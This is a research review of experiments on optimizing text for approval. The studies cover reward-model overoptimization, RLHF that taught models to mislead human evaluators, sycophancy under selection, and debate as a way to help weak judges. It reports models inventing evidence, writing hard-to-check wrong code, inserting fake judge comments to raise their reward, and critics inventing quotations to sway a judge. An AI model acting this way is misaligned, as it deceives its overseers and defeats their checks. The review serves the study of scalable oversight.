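In 2015 the psychologist Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported that repetition made people more likely to believe statements even when they knew enough to judge them. Their data fitted a model in which people rely first on fluency, the ease of processing a statement, and consult what they know only if fluency gives no answer. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) accepts that repetition can affect beliefs about familiar subjects but disputes this order. It reanalyses seven data sets and finds that an improved model in which people consult their knowledge first explains them about as well as the fluency-first model.

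Two new experiments tested the models against each other. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible ones. Repetition raised the number of "true" answers by 0.37, 0.25 and 0.17 standard deviations respectively, and only the knowledge-first model fitted the results. In the second, 126 students saw a fact before each statement. Some, for example, read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, then judged the statement "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine". Relevant facts made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but didn't noticeably change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, but neither model fitted these results well.

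Knowledge therefore protects people from the most obvious falsehoods, but repetition can still sway them. Supplying a relevant fact still seems worthwhile, since it improved the students' judgments far more than repetition harmed them. This is a reason to give labellers assistants that can look things up. But z is supposed to contain lessons that people don't already know, so there may be no familiar fact to retrieve for them.

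### Research ideas before and after the experiment

All these experiments used short statements that researchers had written. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) comes closer to imitative generalization. Experts judged proposals, many written by an AI system, before anyone knew whether they would work, and other researchers then carried out the proposals.

The proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. Experts wrote some of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the others. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored the proposals without knowing who wrote them. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them one idea from a topic they had chosen, 19 by people and 24 by the AI. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote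 it up as a short paper. A group of 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

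Reviewers scored the AI's ideas significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure before the projects were carried out, but lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. On effectiveness, reviewers had overrated the AI ideas by 1.9 points and the human ideas by less than 0.1. Funding the group that seemed more plausible beforehand would have brought no benefit and might have led to worse results.

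The reviewers' errors about AI ideas did not average out to zero, as people's errors did in the earlier example of clear and obscure texts, so hiring more reviewers of the same kind would not have removed them.

The early scores were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would turn out best. The correlation between predicted and final effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so proposals that seemed more exciting at first tended to get lower excitement scores in the end. With 24 ideas, even that correlation could easily be due to chance, and disagreement among a handful of reviewers pushes any correlation towards zero. The results offer little sign that expert judgment was good, though they don't prove it was useless.

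Part of the reason is that reviewers had to imagine the results. One wrote of an AI proposal, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers seldom mentioned weak comparisons or high computing costs until they saw the finished work.

Some of the AI proposals' appeal came from details that researchers did not carry out. One proposal included ratings by native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, though excluding those six did not change the conclusions. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. This resembles causal Goodhart failure, because the proposals had signs of careful planning without the planning itself.

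The comparison has weaknesses. Researchers spent about 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one, although reviewers found the two groups of projects equal in code quality and faithfulness to the original proposals. All the ideas concerned prompting, and today's models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may have much better ideas. Better ideas would score higher once carried out, but that wouldn't by itself make people better at predicting which proposals will succeed.

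Si and colleagues also didn't vary how hard the AI searched for appealing proposals, so their study can't show whether more searching would widen the gap. Tversky and Kahneman built their bias problems to provoke errors, and they warn that the error rates don't show how common such mistakes are in general. A search for high scores might find similar cases without anyone intending it, but their experiments don't show how often it would, or how large the errors would become.

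Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past research to predict which ideas will work, then using its predictions to filter or reward new ones. A learned judge for z could likewise be trained on what turned out to be true instead of what people found plausible. This would require a field with many settled questions that resemble the open ones, and a search could still find texts that the judge overrates.

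## Experiments that optimize text for approval

Si and colleagues measured how far reviewers misjudged a set of proposals, but nobody had searched for the proposals that would impress those reviewers most. Other researchers have run such searches, and some have varied how hard they searched. They optimized short answers, arguments and conversations rather than background texts, usually without anything like the data term, so their results are mainly evidence about the plausibility score.

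### Searching against a learned judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of answers changes as they are optimized more strongly against a learned judge. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and they trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized new answers against a smaller judge and scored the results with the gold judge.

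The experiments used two optimizers, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model that writes the answers to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small judge's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only the small judge's score would have missed the decline.

Two formulas fit the gold scores, each with its own values of α and β:

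best-of-n selection: gain in quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized answers and the original ones. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates and 10 nats for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

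α is the rate at which quality improves early on, and β is the strength of the later decline. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. That is twice the distance but four times the divergence, because the divergence is d squared. If 100 candidates gave the best result, it would take about 5 million to lose the whole gain. Best-of-n selection therefore goes wrong slowly. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original answers, and in its formula the gain is gone at 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

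Larger judges gave higher peaks and gentler declines. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, one of the restraints discussed earlier, only stopped the optimization sooner, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality, as in the earlier example of 1,000 texts, can't produce this decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal failure, meaning that the search reached answers unlike those the small judge was trained on.

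These results all concern M, the gap between the learned judge and the person it imitates. The gold judge is correct by definition, so E, the person's own error, is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that human error can also cause overoptimization and that their experiment leaves it out. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and advised caution in applying the curves to models that could.

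The problem persists without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a model directly on preferences, using GPT-4 to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. Correcting for the tendency to favour long answers did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, which suggests that patching known biases one at a time may not be enough to protect z.

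### More labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a larger set of human comparisons would help. In a simplified model, they proved an upper limit:

gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence that the search may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. (This M is a count and has nothing to do with the judge's error.) The reasoning is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest, so the search can at best find the finest of those 2M. The best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

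Suppose p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter. The gain is then at most 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million, so a thousand times as many comparisons raise the limit by less than 40 percent.

The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to the quality of any other. This is unrealistic, since a real judge learns from one text about similar ones, but the experiments gave much the same result. The researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold judge with 70 billion parameters. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest judge, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is uncertain, but both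 curves are very flat. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log M. Since K is roughly log n for best-of-n selection, ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many candidates. A search for z that tries many more texts would therefore need many more human judgments. It would also need a way to know when to stop. The researchers found each peak by consulting the gold judge, but the equivalent for z is the reflective prior, which nobody running the search could consult.

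### Retraining between rounds

Barnes's procedure retrains the learned judge on new human judgments while the search runs. Gao and colleagues estimated what such retraining could gain. If the optimizer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new judge for each, and if α and β stay the same, their formula gives an extra gain of:

β × d × log k

Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. The α term doesn't change, so retraining doesn't reduce the part of the error that behaves like ordinary noise.

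Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds. In each round, a gold judge with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a small model to score well with a much smaller judge. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting point once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained with every method they tried.

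Judges did best when trained on comparisons from all rounds together, and the writing model did best when it was reset to its original state before each round. A writing model that continued from the previous round did not recover once it had learned to exploit an old judge, even though the new judge was better. Wolf and colleagues used models with fewer than half a billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to large ones. Still, it would be sensible to restart the search for z after retraining the judge, instead of continuing to edit a text that was selected because of the old judge's mistakes.

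### Training that misled human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method of training a model to give answers that people prefer. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks for which they knew the right answers.

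In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The model was trained with one of two learned judges. One judge was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies, and the other on people's ratings of arguments about such passages. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and the judge simulated a hurried human by approving any program that passed the two easiest tests.

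People then evaluated the output. For reading, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were evaluating.

| Task and judge used in training | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
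|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena judge | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, argument judge | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Most of the extra approval was undeserved, because the models' answers were correct barely more often than before. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

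Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics on the economics of academic publishing, and an evaluator agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also argued for one answer throughout, while the untrained model sometimes switched answers partway through. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied more on testing, and its wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. A detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted flaws was no better than guessing on these programs.

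When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. So the judge, not reinforcement learning by itself, made errors persuasive.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the reading experiment and found serious problems with it. The learned judges saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage, so they had little to judge by except how convincing the argument sounded. The model being trained saw only about the first tenth of a typical passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, this was too little to determine the right answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. In the reruns, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

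Chandna and colleagues then gave both the judge and the model the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance but did not fall as the judge's score rose. It had fallen when they reran the original version, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

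Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the judge's information deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long document either. That is a fair defence of the weak judge, but it doesn't explain why the model should have to answer questions about a story it hasn't read. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, but they doubt that the experiment measures how much ordinary training does so. They tested only the setup with the Chatbot Arena judge, one of the three, and did not repeat the human evaluations. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut short, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the full text.

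The two versions of the experiment fit different parts of z. When the judge and the writer can both see the evidence, being right is an easy way to look right, and optimization improves accuracy. Claims in z that the data term tests are in roughly this position. For an untested claim, the judge has nothing to check it against, and the search has no information about whether it is true. The faulty version is an odd model of commercial training but a fairly good model of this second case. In it, optimizing for approval produced invented statistics that people believed even with the passage in front of them.

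### Selecting answers that flatter

In research on language models, sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether selection for approval increases sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Their judge was the preference model, trained partly on human comparisons, that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

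As best-of-n selection increased from 1 candidate to 32, the chosen answers deferred less to users' mistaken suggestions and repeated fewer of their errors. But as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed, the model repeated users' errors more often, and its feedback on their work depended more on whether they said they liked it.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers wrote a bare correction, then had a model write a correction with an explanation and a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception. They made the persuasive reply as convincing as they could by keeping the best of 4,096 attempts. The judge preferred it to the bare correction 95 percent of the time. The judge usually preferred the explained correction to the persuasive reply, but for the most difficult misconceptions it chose the persuasive reply 45 percent of the time. Crowd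 workers without internet access also tended to prefer the truth, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

Sharma and colleagues then used the judge to choose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to flatter. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75 percent of the time. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25 percent, the share of cases in which no candidate was truthful. So in about half the cases, the judge chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available. Selection still reduced sycophancy compared with the original pool, where nearly all the replies were sycophantic.

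Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the direction varies. For each question, let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let U be the share of ordinary answers that score no higher than this one. They proved that:

change in the rate of agreement = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high scorers. As n grows, Uⁿ⁻¹ becomes tiny for all but the very highest scores, so the average answer matters less and less. Suppose that one answer in 100 is flattery that outscores everything else, while all other flattery scores badly. The best of 10 answers is this high-scoring flattery about 10 percent of the time, and the best of 500 is more than 99 percent of the time. A judge can prefer honest answers on average and still select flattery when choosing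 from enough answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. Publicly available judges gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. This fits the mixed results from 2023, since different tests may have contained the two kinds of question in different proportions.

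People may not consistently prefer flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three large collections of human comparisons and finds that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating, on average, than the alternatives. Ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure towards flattery appeared only in some cases, depending on the truth of the claim, the subject and how researchers had collected the labels.

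The search for z has no user to flatter, but its labellers have their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour a sycophantic answer because they share the user's misconception, and that the bias should therefore be worst when the same person writes the question and rates the answers. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the usual remedy of having someone else rate the answers helps only if that person doesn't share the misconception.

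A check on a random sample of claims could find that labellers usually prefer the truth, even if the search selects the minority of claims on which they don't.

### Steering people through a model of their choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) found in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that weaknesses discovered in a model of people can be exploited in people too. A search against a learned judge might therefore find text that also impresses people, though it might find only the judge's quirks.

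Researchers first recorded people's choices in simple games and trained a neural network to predict them. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against that network, and tested the adversary on new human participants. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, either of which might give a reward. The adversary decided when each option would give a reward, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. A player with no reason to favour either option would choose each about half the time. The adversary got people to choose its target option about 70 percent of the time, partly by placing the other option's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to pick it. The adversary also succeeded in two further experiments, on impulsive responses and on trust between players.

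The sequence is close to the one Barnes proposed, and the result shows that such a search can exploit E as well as M. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for text, because the adversary controlled people's rewards and reacted to each choice, whereas z stays the same while people read it. The games also had no data term that could have penalized a successful trick.

### Provers and verifiers

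Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a verifier model against text written to deceive it. A "helpful" prover wrote correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a "sneaky" prover wrote incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded both provers for convincing the verifier, which was a smaller model. The researchers then retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and repeated the process.

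Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. As training went on, people with limited time found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check but became worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

This is encouraging about M but discouraging about E. Retraining improved the verifier because the researchers knew the right answer to every problem and could label each deception correctly. The people received no such training. In the search for z, people like them would label the retraining data, and they would label any deceptive passage that convinced them as plausible. Known answers could supply better labels for the tested claims, but the data term already covers those.

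As a check modelled on the provers, researchers could train a model to write false background texts on subjects where they know the truth, and measure how often labellers accept them. This would at least estimate the labellers' error rate when texts are written to mislead them, an estimate that the guarantees for debate also require.

### Persuasion in conversation

The largest experiments on optimizing text for its effect on people concern politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers measured how much opinions changed and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

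Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. One training method was best-of-n selection, in which a learned judge predicted which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive, and that reply was sent. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most effective strategy was to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, and a model pressed to supply more apparently makes more false claims.

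The concern is that z would show the same pattern, in which text optimized to be believed fills up with specific claims, some of them wrong. But nothing in these conversations penalized false claims, whereas the data term penalizes false claims in z when they are tested. The loss of accuracy in z should therefore be concentrated in the untested claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people moved from an opinion they already had, often on questions of value with no correct answer. This differs from the kind of plausibility that matters for z. A labeller states how probable a factual claim is, perhaps on a subject they have never considered, and may have no earlier opinion that would make them resist persuasion. A fixed text also cannot respond to a particular reader's objections, as a chatbot can.

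As a rough, invented example, if persuasive wording raised a labeller's probability for a claim from 50 to 70 percent, the claim's log probability would rise by 0.34 nats. The false clause in the earlier illustration lost 0.5 nats on each known example it affected, so one relevant known example would outweigh that gain. If no known example were relevant, the whole gain would remain, and the same gain on each of a hundred independent claims would raise the score by 34 nats.

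## Experiments that help the judge: debate, critique and decomposition

In the political experiments, people heard from one chatbot at a time, and nobody argued the other side. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose mistakes. Researchers have mostly compared debate with a judge working alone and with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser. In most of these studies, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

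A background text is more like the single adviser, because judges see no opposing case unless the search supplies an opponent. A search for z keeps whatever scores well, so the opponent must keep helping judges as the arguments become more persuasive than ordinary ones.

### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this with reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. A model playing Alice wrote solutions to competition-style math problems, and a weaker model judged whether her final answer was right. In the baseline, Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in her favor. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticized each solution and received the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

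In the baseline, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, and was doing this about 90 percent of the time before training was a third complete. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the right answers reached 77.3 percent, so Bob closed a little under half of the gap between the baseline's peak and that result.

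A gain of two points is small, but the stability is valuable, because nobody running a search for z would know when to stop.

Bob did not become honest, however. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded anything, and he mixed real objections with quibbles about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited him to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

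The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reviews to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, although her replies included accusations and text in capital letters. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

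Some dishonesty from Bob might be tolerable in a search for z. If his false objections lowered every text's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. But some true claims are easier to cast doubt on than others, and an unfamiliar claim with no supporting record would be easy to cast doubt on. The search might then favour a text that contains familiar errors over one that contains surprising but true claims.

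Three further results are relevant to z:

- **Comparing pairs.** The judge saw two solutions and chose the better one. Alice learned to exploit this judge faster than in the baseline. Barnes's labellers also compare pairs of texts, and this result suggests that the format gives no protection by itself.
- **Persuading the judge of the truth.** Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers rewarded him for that. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict, he improved only slowly. A critic who knows that a claim is false may still be unable to get the judge to agree.
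- **Starting with a dishonest writer.** The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. They consider this a mild test, because an aim that a model had learned in training might be much harder to remove.

### Selection with a critic

Best-of-n selection is closer to the search for z than reinforcement learning is. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested it in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each of 28 questions, an AI model wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of every answer and 20 rebuttals of every critique, or more than 50,000 pieces of text per question. A weaker model scored the results. The researchers could then use these scores to calculate what would happen if each side chose the best of any number of attempts.

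On programming problems, selecting the answer the judge rated highest made the chosen programs more likely to win and less likely to be correct. This happened with no more than 20 candidates, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that best-of-n selection goes wrong only slowly as n grows. However, the judge here was weak and gave its verdict in a single token, without reasoning. On visual puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so selecting by a weak judge's ratings does not always reduce accuracy.

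Adding a critic stopped the decline on the programming problems. Adding a rebuttal helped further on those problems and on the puzzles, but reduced accuracy on formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference, though there were too few questions to rule out a small effect. The researchers suspect that a stronger critic might matter more under a harder search. Some of the accuracy curves had begun to bend downwards even with a critic present.

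So a critic can delay overoptimization, but neither experiment shows for how long. Christiano's more ambitious version would have a trained model search through far more than 20 texts. The two experiments also measured accuracy on questions with checkable answers. An opponent can run a program on a new input or find the wrong line in a calculation, but it has no similar evidence to show the judge when a claim has no consequences for the known data.

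### What the critic has to know

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked why debate helps in some experiments and not in others. They tested five pairs of models on programming and visual logic, with the stronger model of each pair as debater and the weaker as judge. The judge could see the whole problem, so it lacked ability rather than information. In the baseline, a single adviser defended its own answer and never had to argue for one it thought wrong, which makes this baseline harder to beat than most.

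For three pairs, a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. A simpler prompt reduced one of these gains to 7 points. For the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference. To help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairs without a clear gain, judges checked the answers much less often once they had a critic.

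Where debate worked, most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. The first critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and reported that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of ability.

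If their conditions also apply to background texts, critics would need to be better than people at recognizing implausible claims, and labellers would need to be able to check what the critics say. The first condition seems likely to hold when a claim conflicts with published research that the critic has read. But when a claim is unlike anything on record, the critic may have only its own training to go on, and nobody can easily test whether it judges plausibility better than a person does.

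### People who start with a false belief

Errors that many people share are a particular danger for z, so the most relevant human experiments are those in which judges start with a mistaken view. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half held a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, read an argument by a stronger AI model, and chose again.

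Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent). The debate result is encouraging but modest, because about half of the improvement only brought people up to the 50 percent they would get by guessing between two statements. They started below that level because so many of them held false beliefs.

Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when the researchers grouped participants and combined their votes, weighting each vote by the voter's confidence. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve on the conclusions people had drawn from the debate.

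*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied beliefs that people hold more strongly. Half of the 68 participants accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and half were sceptical of it. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, in which the AI systems could cite relevant sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and changed from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with an adviser. Sceptics gained as much from debate as the other participants.

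The average change with an adviser was small, but judges often switched answers in both directions. Judges who were wrong switched in 75 percent of sessions when the adviser argued for the right answer, and judges who were right switched in 51 percent when the adviser argued for the wrong one. People could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but bad arguments often persuaded them when no one replied. A background text that no one argues against would have a similar advantage over its readers.

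### When the judge is a model

The search mostly uses the learned judge, so a method that helps only people would affect that judge only through the labels they provide. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, with mixed results. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, but that drop could be due to chance.

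The researchers also told some judges to hold a false general belief. Debate then reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 percent but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. Both judges still got most questions wrong after a more capable model told them the truth. The researchers had also told judges to change their minds only for sufficiently strong reasons, so some judges may have kept their answers because they were following instructions. A learned judge has a similar conflict because it is meant to predict what people would say, including their mistakes. If people change their minds after a debate, the model should learn to predict that too, but only if its training examples include people who have heard the debate.

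Discussion can spread errors among identical AI judges. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8 percent of the time and adopted a correct one 17.7 percent of the time. In groups of different models with different invented backgrounds, the figures were 18.7 and 25.8 percent. Increasing the group size from three to seven judges did not help significantly, which fits the earlier point that averaging more ratings does not remove a mistake that most raters share.

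In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, model judges that imitated particular kinds of people were 78.5 percent accurate after debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the human participants. But a judge that is more accurate than the people it imitates is not imitating them perfectly. In imitative generalization, this difference would count as M, the learned judge's error, even though it moves the score closer to the truth.

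Debaters may also respond to what they know about the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models could choose which side to defend, and they often changed sides when given a description of a judge whose views conflicted with their earlier answer. Two of the models did this more when they had no opponent. But models argued more persuasively when their side matched their earlier answer, which favours the true answer in a debate if the models are usually right. It may be safest not to tell a model that writes z what its labellers believe.

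### Earlier experiments with hidden stories

Most of the earlier human experiments limited the judges' information rather than choosing less able judges. The debaters could read a long story, and the judge had to answer a question about it without reading it all. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote a convincing argument for each of two answers. Reading both arguments did not make judges more accurate than working alone. The same group reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either.

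Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by using experienced student debaters and letting judges ask questions for as many rounds as they liked. Debaters could also show the judge short quotations that software had checked against the story. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after talking to a single human adviser. Dishonest human advisers deceived the judge 40 percent of the time.

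When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, judges were about as accurate with debate (78 percent) as with consultancy (80 percent). GPT-4 was bad at lying, and judges did better when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. The comparison suggests that greater skill makes a single adviser more dangerous but a debate more informative, though it covered only two levels of skill.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested that trend directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They made 20 AI debaters of varying persuasiveness by using several models, best-of-n selection and revisions based on another model's critiques. They measured persuasiveness by how often each debater won. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. With a single adviser, judges were less accurate when the adviser was more persuasive, because selection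 improved dishonest arguments more than honest ones.

These are the main results with human judges:

| Study | What the judges lacked | Accuracy without help | After a single adviser | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expertise, sources | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
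| Carro and colleagues | Expertise | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

The studies used different questions and debaters, so the rows are not directly comparable. Still, accuracy with debate was highest where judges did not have a story that the debaters could quote, and lowest where judges knew little about the subject and many began with a false belief. Labellers who shared a misconception about something in z would also begin with a false belief.

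Later work supports Khan and colleagues' result, but only in some settings. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a model to debate itself about stories hidden from the judges, which raised the judges' accuracy by about 4 points. Training single advisers to persuade judges produced no similar gain. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that more persuasive debaters helped judges slightly when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judges. On tasks without such a text, such as mathematics, neither the debaters' strength nor the judges' accuracy varied much.

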